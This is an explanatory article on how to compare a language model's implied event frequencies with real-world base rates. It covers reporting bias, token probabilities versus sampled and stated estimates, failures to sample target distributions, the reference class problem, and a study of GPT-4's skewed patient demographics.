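# Comparing a Language Model's Predicted Event Frequencies with Real-World Base Rates

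## The world, the text about it, and what the model says

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. Much of that text implies something about how common things are, even when no one has asked about frequency. If a model writes a hundred stories about nurses and ninety-five of the nurses are women, the stories imply that 95% of nurses are women, and a reader can compare that figure with the share among real nurses.

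Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of the trains on a commuter line arrive late over one year. That is the base rate, which is how often an event or trait occurs in a stated real population, place and period. Suppose also that a model is asked for a hundred separate diary entries by a commuter on that line, and the train is late in 60 of them. The predicted frequency is then 60 percent. This is how often the model's output implies that the event occurs, under a stated way of asking. The definition includes the way of asking because the same model might well answer "about 10 percent" to a direct question about late trains. The gap between 60 and 10 percent is the divergence. Whether a divergence is a fault depends on the standard used to judge it, since a commuter has little reason to write a diary entry about a train that arrived on time.

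A model's implied frequencies come from its training. In the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the word that actually came next a higher probability in future. Over an enormous number of these adjustments, the model learns grammar and a good deal about the world, because knowing about the world helps it predict words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy ...", where "hair" is a much better guess than "car". But the procedure never checks the text against the world. If writers mostly mention trains when the trains are late, the model learns to expect late trains in sentences about trains.

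In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good answers, then have people or other models rate its answers and adjust it towards the kind that rate well. This turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, but it can also change how often things appear in the model's output. If raters mark down stories in which every engineer is a man, the model will write fewer of them, regardless of how often engineers are men in the training text or in labor statistics.

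There are therefore three distributions to distinguish: what happens, what people write about it, and what the model produces. A distribution is a set of shares that add up to the whole, such as the shares of trains that run late and on time. A study that compares a model's output directly with census figures leaves out the text. It can measure how far the model diverges from the world, but it cannot show whether the divergence comes from what people wrote or from how the model was trained.

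### What people leave out

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens. A lot of older software for extracting knowledge from text was built on roughly the assumption that the two match. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) presents cases where that assumption fails, using word counts from a Google collection of about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times and "blinked" 390,692 times, about seven to one, although nearly everyone blinks thousands of times a day and very few people ever commit murder or are murdered. "Was late" occurs 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, about fifteen to one. "Inhaled" outnumbers "exhaled" almost six to one, although people must do both about equally often.

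Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias. Texts over-report unusual things and under-report ordinary ones, relative to how often they happen. Counts of single words measure the bias only roughly, because one murder can fill thousands of pages, novels count as much as newspapers, and nobody knows how many times people blink worldwide. They set out only to show that the bias exists, since a full account would need real-world frequencies that nobody has collected. Their best example is transport, where US figures for 2006 provide real-world frequencies to compare with the text.

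| | Crashes, US, 2006 | Miles traveled per crash | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column divides the mentions by the crashes. Its exact values are not very reliable, because the web text covers many countries and years while the crash figures cover one country in one year. The order of the values is more reliable. Per mile, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often, so someone judging by mentions would wrongly conclude that planes are more dangerous.

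The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity partly explains why people write this way. It holds that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more, so they leave out what their listeners already assume. People don't mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow, though they would mention that a man has one leg or that a pencil is blue. When they say they bought a book, they don't add that they paid for it and then owned it. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also like to talk about what interests them, whether it is rare or common.

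How often people write about something depends on more than how rare it is. A scratch on the left bicep is fairly unusual but too trivial to report. People do mention brown hair when they describe someone, even though it is common. Brown hair has 594,997 mentions in the text counts and red hair has 382,989, so red hair still has a far larger share of mentions than of actual heads. The bias also varies by genre, since sports pages over-report matches relative to crimes and other kinds of publication have other biases. So no single correction factor would turn frequencies in text back into frequencies in the world.

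Software had this problem well before language models. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that period was. Knext, a program that extracted general statements from text, produced "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times.

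Still, writing does contain hints about ordinary life. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" makes sense only if people normally sleep every day. A model that can use these hints may learn more than it would from raw counts, so it may not reproduce all of the skew in the text. Experiments are needed to measure how much it does reproduce.

Kauf and colleagues ran an early experiment on a related question. They tested which sentence in each of 1,215 slightly different pairs a model rated as more probable. In the revised version of their paper, the five models range from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023). The models almost always preferred "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher." They did less well, though still better than chance, on pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny," where both events are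 possible but one is more likely. Reporting bias could explain some of that difference. So could the fact that the laptop sentence breaks a simple rule about what kinds of things can buy something, which must be easier to learn than which of two possible events is more likely. These models had no post-training and are far weaker than those of 2026, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

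### The television answer

Researchers were comparing fictional worlds with official statistics decades before anyone could do so with a language model. George Gerbner and Larry Gross of the University of Pennsylvania did it with American television, most famously in their 1976 paper *Living with Television*. Television drama has a population of men and women, old people, doctors, police officers and murder victims, which researchers can count. Their project began in 1967, and by 1979 Gerbner and colleagues had data on 1,674 programs and 4,785 major characters.

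*Trends in Network Television Drama and Viewer Conceptions of Social Reality, 1967-1979* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) gives the fullest account of the method. In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976, 64 percent of major characters took part in violence, as perpetrators, victims or both, compared with 30 percent of all characters. The researchers compared these shares with a rate of 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people, which they attributed to the 1970 census. The gap between 64 and 30 percent comes entirely from the choice of whom to count, because major characters were involved in violence more often than minor ones.

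The researchers turned this comparison into a survey question, which asked people whether their chance of being involved in some kind of violence in any given week was about one in ten or about one in a hundred. One in ten was the "television answer," closer to the world of television drama, while one in a hundred represented real life. If heavy viewers choose the television answer more often than light viewers of similar age, education and so on, television may be part of the reason.

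In a national survey from 1979, heavy viewers chose the television answer more often, but many light viewers chose it too. Among people with low incomes, 84 percent of both groups gave that answer, and among people with higher incomes, 62 percent of light viewers did. The "real life" option was also rather high. A one-in-a-hundred chance every week comes to about 40 percent over a year, if each week is independent, while the highest crime figure that Gerbner and colleagues quote is 3.3 per 100 people over the age of 12. "Some kind of violence" may cover more than crime, but the answer meant to represent reality still needed as much checking as the television answer.

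Researchers also compared jobs on screen with jobs in the real workforce. In *American Television*, Gerbner told the Los Angeles Times that police, lawyers, judges and doctors were "vastly overrepresented" on the screen. *Occupational Aspirations*, a later study of G-rated films, found that 268 of the 333 speaking characters with a job, or 80.5 percent, were male, whereas women made up 49.9 percent of workers on US payrolls in July 2009.

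Researchers have disputed ever since whether television changes what viewers believe. Doob and MacDonald argued from Canadian data that the link between viewing and fear was spurious, and Wober found little support for it in England. In their chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), Gerbner and his colleagues put the typical correlation between viewing and belief at about 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match, and defended it against critics who thought it too small to matter.

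The counting half of the method holds up despite that dispute, and it is easy to apply to AI. In *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) started from the scripts of 160 US films released between 1990 and 2019. They used a language model to condense the dialogue and actions of 734 lead characters into profiles. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer three questions from the World Values Survey as each character would, including whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. The simulated male and female characters differed a good deal more on these questions than real American men and women, who differ modestly. On average, the characters were also more egalitarian than the public about political leaders and university education, but less egalitarian about jobs.

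Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that films exaggerate the differences between men and women before any model trains on them. They want researchers to compare the text with the world as well as the model with the text. That advice seems right, but the evidence about films is weaker, because a model wrote all the answers and may have added some of the extra difference. They acknowledge this and leave separating the films' effect from the model's to later work.

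### Where the comparison matters

How much a divergence matters depends on how people use the output. A person who asks whether it is safe to fly, or to walk home at night, needs the base rate for people in their position. Advice based on how often writers mention each kind of crash would steer them away from flying and toward riding a motorcycle, which is more dangerous.

Simulated populations are even more vulnerable to errors in frequency. Some researchers now use models in place of survey respondents, or have them represent a public by writing personas, which are invented people with a name, age, job and other traits. Each persona can be believable even when the collection has far too many engineers and hardly any retired people. Finding this problem requires counting traits across the whole collection, because it isn't visible in any single persona.

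Forecasters often start with how often similar events have happened before, then adjust for the details of the case. Suppose they are estimating the chance that a ceasefire will hold. If they take their starting figure from news coverage that dwells on ceasefires that collapsed, it will be too low, and careful reasoning about the details may never correct it.

Skewed event frequencies are harder to judge in stories. Readers of crime fiction do not want a realistic murder rate, and one story with a murder in it misleads nobody. But a model can write millions of stories, and if they all share the same skew, together they depict an invented population much like the one Gerbner's coders counted. In both cases, it is unsettled what the audience takes away.

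## Three ways to read a predicted frequency from a model

Researchers mostly read a predicted frequency from a model in one of three ways, and the result depends on which they use. They look up the probabilities the model gives to the next word, count how often the event happens across many separate outputs, or ask the model directly for a figure. For the commuter line, they could check how probable "late" is after "This morning my train was", count the late trains in a hundred diary entries written by the model, or ask it what percentage of trains arrive late. Findings from two studies of the same model may seem to conflict only because the researchers used different methods.

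### From output to number

A token probability is the probability a model gives to a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). To read one, a researcher writes a prompt that stops just before the word that names the outcome, such as "The coin landed on", and looks up the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Suppose these are 0.42 and 0.18. The other 0.40 is spread over thousands of other tokens. The researcher usually drops these and rescales the rest, so heads gets 0.42/0.60, or 70 percent. This also hides refusals, which would start with some other token, perhaps "Sorry", so a careful researcher reports how much probability was dropped.

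Some of the dropped probability may belong to other wordings of heads, such as "the heads side". Different wordings of the same event split its probability, so the researcher has to sort possible continuations by the event they describe and add up the probabilities in each group. (The probability of a longer wording is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.) Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that the sorting soon gets difficult, because it is unclear whether "probably heads" should count as heads, and a long answer may describe several events at once.

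A sampled frequency is the share of many outputs that contain the event or trait. The researcher sends the same prompt perhaps 200 times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. A program or a person then sorts and counts the outputs. Pooling different wordings is easier here because the researcher only has to cover the ones the model produced. Chance adds some error. If the model's underlying rate is 70 percent, the share in a sample of 200 outputs will typically be off by about three percentage points.

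Researchers need an explicit rule for counting refusals. Suppose 120 of 200 outputs are heads, 40 are tails and 40 decline to guess. Heads makes up 60 percent of all outputs but 75 percent of the usable ones. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) leaves out unusable answers, as many studies do. Leaving them out is harmless if the model refuses equally often whatever the answer would have been, but that is hard to believe for a topic such as assault.

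For one-word answers, a sampled frequency is close to the token probability. If the software draws each token according to the model's own probabilities, the frequency approaches the token probability as the number of calls grows. Researchers use this to approximate token probabilities that a company keeps hidden. In a story, however, whether the nurse in the last paragraph is a woman may depend on hundreds of earlier word choices, so no single token probability captures how often the model makes the nurse a woman.

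A stated estimate is the number a model gives when asked directly how common something is. The researcher names the population, place and period, asks for a percentage or a full set of shares, and checks that the shares add up to 100. Because the question defines the event, there is little need to combine different outputs that mean the same thing, though the researcher still needs a rule for converting an answer like "mostly heads" into a number. One output per question can be enough, but a refusal then leaves that question without an estimate. When Jang and colleagues asked three small open models for the spread of opinion on 100 survey questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave usable answers to only 82. If the missing questions were the hard ones, its average error is lower than it would have been across all 100.

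### The biased coin

Wagner and Abend show why these readings can differ even in an ideal model, using the example of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time.

A model that has only learned to imitate text will reproduce the share of heads in the text. Suppose a fraction *h* of the relevant sentences report heads, and the model gives "heads" the probability *q*. The training penalty, averaged over those sentences, is −*h* log *q* − (1 − *h*) log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* = *h*. But *h* need not equal 0.7. People may write "heads" more often because it is the usual example, and Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models are biased towards heads even when the prompt describes a fair coin.

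Suppose developers reward the model for guessing the next flip correctly. If it answers "heads" with probability *q*, it will be right with probability 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. If it matches the coin, with *q* = 0.7, it will be right 58 percent of the time. If it always answers "heads", it will be right 70 percent of the time, the highest possible rate. So training should push both the token probability and the sampled frequency of "heads" toward 1, even if the model knows exactly how often the coin lands heads.

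Only the stated estimate has 70 percent as its target, because the correct answer to "How often does this coin land heads?" is the base rate. A model rewarded for accuracy gets no extra reward for exaggerating that rate, though its estimate may still be wrong.

### Why a token probability is not an event probability

The coin illustrates a more general argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A token probability belongs to a piece of text. It gives the chance that the model will output "heads", and anyone who treats it as the chance of heads needs a reason for doing so.
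2. In a model that imitates text, the reason would have to be that writers report every outcome faithfully. Reporting bias rules that out, and Wagner and Abend suggest that it is why models tend to describe bananas as green.
3. In a model trained to answer questions, two things would have to hold. The model would need a correct estimate of the chance, and it would have to answer at random in proportion to that estimate. A reward for correct answers discourages the randomness, as the coin showed.
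4. A stated estimate needs only the correct estimate, because giving it is the accurate answer.

They conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model report it explicitly, unless someone has trained a separate probability estimator. They also think that researchers who call models "overconfident" because an answer's token probability exceeds its chance of being right are often comparing two numbers that were never supposed to match.

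Gordon and Van Durme's word counts make the second premise hard to dispute. The third is weaker. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so the probabilities need not reach 1. More importantly, the premise covers guesses but not requests for a random draw. If a prompt asks for one flip of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, there is no hidden outcome to guess. A model that outputs "heads" on every call has failed to do what the prompt asked, and calling the result a category error would understate that failure.

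The fourth premise shows what a stated estimate is meant to measure, but not that the estimate is accurate. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance do not happen 70 percent of the time. They cite evidence that token probabilities are worse calibrated.

Sometimes a token probability or a sampled frequency is the right measure. Someone who asks what readers will find in a model's stories should count stories, since the output itself is the object of study. Token probabilities can also match event rates if a text-imitating model learned from complete and honest records, or if the prompt describes an observer who saw the coin and always reports the result. The income predictions from census records, covered under wealth, are one test of whether token probabilities can serve as predictions about individuals.

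### When every draw comes out the same

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the three readings on opinion surveys and book preferences. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for two distributions to match. The distance runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-4's token probabilities were 0.55 away from the human answers, worse than giving every option an equal share (0.36). The distance fell to 0.28 when GPT-4 wrote out a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and its stated estimates were closest, at 0.23. Part of the sequence's error comes from its length, because even 30 draws from the human distribution itself would be off by about 0.12.

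Jang and colleagues tested separate calls, which is how most simulated surveys work. They made 200 calls for each target distribution, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. Asked to pick from 1 to 5 with equal chances, the model returned the same number in 94.3 percent of calls. On five uneven targets, at least 98 percent of calls gave the same answer. When asked to pick A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the model returned A in all 200 calls, and with the percentages swapped it returned B in all 200. The instruction changed only which answer the model repeated.

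When the prompt gave no instruction about shares, GPT-4o's token probabilities favored A over B by roughly 665 to one. Asking for a 70/30 split raised the ratio to about 2.5 million to one. Raising a sampling setting called temperature flattens such odds, but reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Asking for a more careful procedure did not help much either. In one version, GPT-4o had to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it fell below 0.7. The model followed the rule every time, but all its numbers lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. Across five targets, the average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight ways of asking for single draws. Asking for a list of 20 draws or for the probabilities brought the distance down to 0.03.

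That contrast is a little unfair, since the prompt had already stated the target and the model only had to repeat it in another form. A test on survey questions is more telling. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and put each to GPT-4o under 100 personas, with one call per persona. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from Pew's results. When a single call per question asked for the distribution of answers, without personas, the estimates were 0.22 away. Even on the 25 questions where these stated estimates were worst, they were closer to Pew's results than the persona answers were (0.34 versus 0.49).

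The model answered each of 100 pairs of persona and question 50 times, and for 57 pairs it gave the same answer every time. A real respondent would also mostly repeat an answer, but a persona defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party stands for many people who disagree with each other, and identical answers leave out that disagreement. Drawing the personas from the actual respondents to each question did not reduce the error.

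The fault seems to get worse in post-training. Jang and colleagues compared three small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. The table gives the average distance from five target distributions.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The models were not good samplers even before instruction training, and Llama was an exception to the trend because the training brought it closer to a 70/30 split. The pretrained models also had three worked examples in the prompt, while the instructed ones had none. To rule out the prompt as the cause, the researchers kept it fixed and added the instruction-training update to Qwen2.5 in increasing amounts. The distance rose from 0.20 with none of the update to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 1.25 times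 the update. More training on computer code did not have this effect, so the cause is probably specific to teaching a model to give preferred answers. Nobody has run the same comparison on the largest models.

Newer and larger models have the problem to varying degrees. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 all 200 times it was asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 returned its most common answer, 73, in only 11 percent of calls and used 59 different numbers, but it still missed most of the targets that Jang and colleagues set.

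In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 mathematical distributions. They collected 1,000 numbers in a single long output and another 1,000 through separate calls, then used a statistical test to check whether the numbers could have come from the target distribution. In the long outputs, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions and the best passed on six. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none. A test on 1,000 draws detects even small deviations, so the pass rates may make the models look worse than a measure of their typical error would.

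That doubt does not apply to their more practical test, in which they asked six models for 1,000 separate descriptions of a person in a coat, to be used as prompts for an image generator. The instructions gave census shares for gender and ethnicity as targets. Men were supposed to make up 49.5 percent of the descriptions, but they made up 75 percent of GPT-4o's and 2.8 percent of Llama 4 Scout's. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20 percent, and 96 percent of Llama 3.3's coats were green. Since the models were given the correct shares, a skewed sample does not by itself prove that a model lacks the base rate.

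Long outputs differ from separate calls because, within one output, what a model writes can depend on what it has already written. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's lists of 20 "draws" came out in nearly the same order each time, and that for a fair coin it alternated heads and tails. A list like this is better understood as a stated estimate written out in full than as a sample.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, covers stronger models and shows where sampling works. It compared sampled and stated distributions with human choices in economic games and human answers to a personality questionnaire. The table shows how far the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the human ones, measured on a scale from 0 to 100 for the games and on the questionnaire's own answer scale. In the questionnaire task shown here, the model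 saw all of a person's other answers and filled in the missing one.

| Model | Games, sampled | Games, stated | Missing answer, sampled | Missing answer, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

In the games, the three general-purpose models did far better when they stated the distribution, but Centaur-70B, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, did better when sampled. So whether stated estimates are better depends on what a model has learned to do.

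The result for the missing answers is more surprising, because sampling was slightly better there for all four models. A likely reason is that each prompt contained a real person's answers, so the variety came from the people rather than the model. When the prompt gave only demographic details, Claude Opus 5's sampled answers had an error of 0.73, compared with 0.36 for its stated ones. That fits with the failure of the Pew personas, whose six traits are weak predictors of anyone's opinions.

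### Putting the spread back

The simplest remedy is to have the model state the distribution and then use an ordinary random number generator to draw from it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that powerful models can also turn a random seed in the prompt into draws from a target distribution, although they fail when they have to supply the randomness themselves. For a set of stories, a program could first draw each character's sex and job and then ask the model to write about that character. This works only for traits that someone has listed in advance, and no list will include every trait.

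When a simulation needs one answer per persona, Jang and colleagues suggest shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the question between calls. This reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36, which is still much larger than the 0.22 for stated estimates.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) goes further by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Before training, the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8 percent for a coin with a 0.5 percent chance of heads. The method samples 64 answers to the same prompt and scores each one by whether it is too common or too rare among the other 63. The score is 2(*q* − *p*), where *q* is the answer's target share and *p* is its share among the other 63. If the target for heads is 70 percent and the group contains 63 heads and one tails, the tails answer scores +0.6 and each heads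 answer about −0.57, so training makes tails more likely.

After training, the probability of heads on the 0.5 percent coin fell to 4.1 percent, which was much closer to the target but still about eight times too high. To judge the method overall, Arabi and colleagues subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance. The remaining error fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on the main training targets, and from 0.589 to 0.376 on five families of distributions that the model had never seen in training. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed. A separate round of training on opinion data and on draws from an urn removed 80 to 92 percent of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, but lowered the score on the general knowledge test by about two points.

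How a study counts unusable answers also matters here. During training, Arabi and colleagues treated them as an outcome with a target of zero, so the model learned to avoid them. They excluded these answers from the final error and reported their rate separately. They also found that the untrained model could only partly describe distributions it could not sample accurately. It could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, but the individual probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its draws.

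*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) also reports improvements that carried over to new distributions, in experiments with 12 models from four families. So the failure to sample looks like a product of current training methods rather than a permanent limit of language models. But these remedies mostly teach a model to follow a specified distribution, and a model that samples accurately from a wrong distribution will still give wrong frequencies.

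### Stories and stated estimates

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) is a typical study of stories. It counted the male and female characters in stories that several models wrote about 106 occupations, and compared the shares with US labor statistics and with people's stereotypes. Women made up more than 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. If someone asked the same models what percentage of workers in each occupation are women, and the answers came close to the labor statistics, the two results would not conflict, because the stories show what readers will encounter and the estimates show what people will be told when they ask for a figure.

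Even a model that had learned the exact base rates could produce this pattern. If it wrote each story about the most typical worker, the stories about an occupation that is 60 percent female would feature only women, just as the 70 percent coin always gives heads. This would not explain why women also dominate the stories about occupations where most workers are men. Something else would have to affect the output, perhaps a drift of samples towards an ideal, which a later section discusses.

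The stated estimate is the relevant reading for a question like whether it is safe to fly, while the sampled frequency is the relevant one for a population of personas, however accurate the model's stated estimates are. Token probabilities are most useful for measuring how training or a change of wording affects the next word, and are a poor basis for claims about how often things happen in the world.

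It helps to take more than one reading from the same model, because the solution depends on which readings are wrong. If the stated estimate is right but the sample is skewed, using that estimate to draw the traits outside the model may fix the problem. If the stated estimate is also wrong, this will reproduce the error, and the user needs a better figure from another source.

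## Which real-world figure to compare with

To measure a divergence, a researcher must choose a real-world figure to compare with the predicted frequency, and there are usually several candidates. Suppose a model writes a hundred stories about a primary school teacher, and the teacher is a woman in 85 of them (an invented number). Suppose also that the aim is to match reality. A later section discusses whether the stories ought to do that or ought to give men and women equal shares.

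The table compares the 85 percent with real figures. The US figures come from the National Center for Education Statistics' *Characteristics of Public School Teachers* (2023), the world figure from UNESCO's *Women lead for learning* (2025), and the regional figures from a fact sheet by the Teacher Task Force (2023), an international alliance that works on teaching.

| Reference | Women among teachers | Gap for a model at 85% |
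|---|---|---|
| US public elementary schools, 2020–21 | 89% | −4 points |
| Primary schools, Europe and Northern America, 2020 | 87% | −2 points |
| US public schools, all levels, 2020–21 | 77% | +8 points |
| Primary schools, world, 2023 | 68% | +17 points |
| Primary schools, sub-Saharan Africa, 2020 | 47% | +38 points |

All of these figures describe real teachers, but a researcher would conclude that the model writes slightly too few women if they used the first figure, and far too many if they used the world figure.

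### The choices behind a figure

The choice of population determines who is counted. If a set of personas represents a country's adults, the researcher needs figures for all adults. Even accurate figures for the share of workers in each occupation would be the wrong reference, because they leave out people without jobs, such as retired people and many students.

The prompt often determines which country's figures to use. If it asks for a teacher in Kenya, the researcher should use figures for Kenya. If it names no country, its language doesn't help much, since people write English in Nigeria and India as well as in the United States. The researcher could use figures for the country where most of the model's users live, or for the whole world. Adding a country to the prompt makes the choice clear, but then the experiment no longer tests what the model does when the prompt doesn't name one.

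The year matters more in some places than in others. Women's share of primary teachers in Southern Asia rose from 38 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2020, so a table from 2000 would be badly out of date by 2020. In US public schools, the split between male and female teachers did not measurably change between 2011–12 and 2020–21. A story set in 1950 should be compared with figures from around 1950, if they are available.

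The definition of the category can matter as much as the country. If the prompt says only "teacher", the US share of women could be 89 percent for elementary teachers, 64 percent for secondary teachers or 77 percent for both together. The National Center for Education Statistics classifies teachers by the grades they teach, counts kindergarten as elementary and leaves out people who teach only prekindergarten. UNESCO has a separate category for pre-primary teachers, 93 percent of whom are women, so its primary category may not match the American elementary category exactly. The UNESCO series leaves out principals who don't teach, according to Our World in Data's *Share of teachers who are women* (2026), but a model asked for a story about a teacher might well write about one.

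The last choice is the unit. Both teacher series are head counts, so someone who teaches one day a week counts as much as someone who teaches five. Units are easy to mix up when the numbers look alike. UNESCO reports that in 2019 women were 16 percent of primary school principals in 14 French-speaking African countries, and that 18 percent of grade 5 students in Cambodia attended schools with female principals. The Cambodian figure is a share of students, so if women there tend to run smaller schools, their share of principals is higher than 18 percent.

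Units cause more trouble with events. On the commuter line from earlier, 10 percent of trains run late. If the late ones are mostly packed rush-hour trains, perhaps 20 percent of passenger journeys end late. Almost everyone who uses the line all year will be late at least once. Diary entries about a single trip should therefore include a late arrival about 20 percent of the time, while stories about a commuter's whole year should almost always include a late train.

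For events that can happen to the same person repeatedly, statisticians often report rates in person-years. One person-year is one person observed for one year, so 500 people observed for two years make 1,000 person-years. If those people have 20 bad falls, the rate is 20 per 1,000 person-years, whether 20 people fell once or five people fell four times each. But the share of people who fell is 4 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second. A researcher who counts how many invented characters have a bad fall needs the share of real people who have one over a period as long as the stories cover.

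### One person, many classes

Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. A reference class is the group within which someone counts how often a thing happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a man who wants to know his probability of living to 80. He is also a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs between most of these groups. If a probability is just a frequency within a group, he has one probability as a man and another as a non-smoker, and no single probability of his own. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, face versions of the same problem.

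The obvious answer is to use the narrowest class that fits, but narrow classes soon run out of people. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard example. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if he is treated as one of the crowd, 10 percent as a Scout and 33 percent as a Canadian, and there is nobody else like him to count. (The numbers contain a slip. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven payers the puzzle works as intended.)

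Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two computer models predict which patients will return to the hospital, and they have done equally well on every test so far but disagree about many patients. Researchers can take all the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second does and count how many return. At least one of the models must be wrong about that group, and researchers can use the count to correct it. So two models cannot both fit all the evidence and still disagree widely, although the right probability for any one patient remains unsettled.

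That helps when comparing frequencies, because a hundred outputs form a group and the researcher never has to say how likely it was that one particular teacher would be a woman. But the remedy depends on outcomes that someone can check, such as whether patients return. A fictional teacher in an unnamed country has no real country to look up, so the researcher has to choose a reference class and defend the choice.

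### Which way the percentage runs

"How common is the disease among Black Americans?" and "What share of patients with the disease are Black?" sound similar but have different answers. They differ in the direction of conditioning, meaning which fact is given and which one the percentage describes. The first answer is a percentage of Black Americans, and the second is a percentage of patients with the disease.

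An invented town of 10,000 people shows how far apart the answers can be.

| | People | With the disease | Rate within the group | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 43% |
| Group B | 8,000 | 80 | 1% | 57% |

People in group A are three times as likely to have the disease, yet most patients belong to group B, because group B is four times as large. Bayes' rule converts one kind of percentage into the other:

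P(A | disease) = P(disease | A) × P(A) / P(disease)

The vertical bar means "given". Here the rule gives 0.03 × 0.2 / 0.014, or about 0.43, where 0.014 is the share of the whole town with the disease (140 people out of 10,000).

If a prompt supplies the disease and leaves the patient open, the right reference is the last column, so 43 out of 100 invented patients should come from group A. Someone who compared only the rates, 3 percent against 1 percent, would expect 75 out of 100, which is 32 too many. If they used 75 as the reference, a model that made the same mistake would appear perfectly accurate.

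Zack, Lehman and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024). They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to describe a patient with each of 18 conditions. For each condition, they sent ten different prompts 100 times each, then compared the race and gender of the 1,000 patients described with US estimates from a review of the medical literature. They call each group's share of patients "prevalence", which usually means how common a disease is within a population, but they correctly compare GPT-4's patients with real patients who have the same condition.

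GPT-4 described a Black patient in 966 of 1,000 cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and 810 of those patients were women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of the disease. But Black people are about 12 percent of the US population, so by Bayes' rule they would have to be around 200 times as likely as other Americans to have sarcoidosis for the figure of 966 to be accurate. GPT-4 also described too many men with COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women about equally. It generally described too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it described too many.

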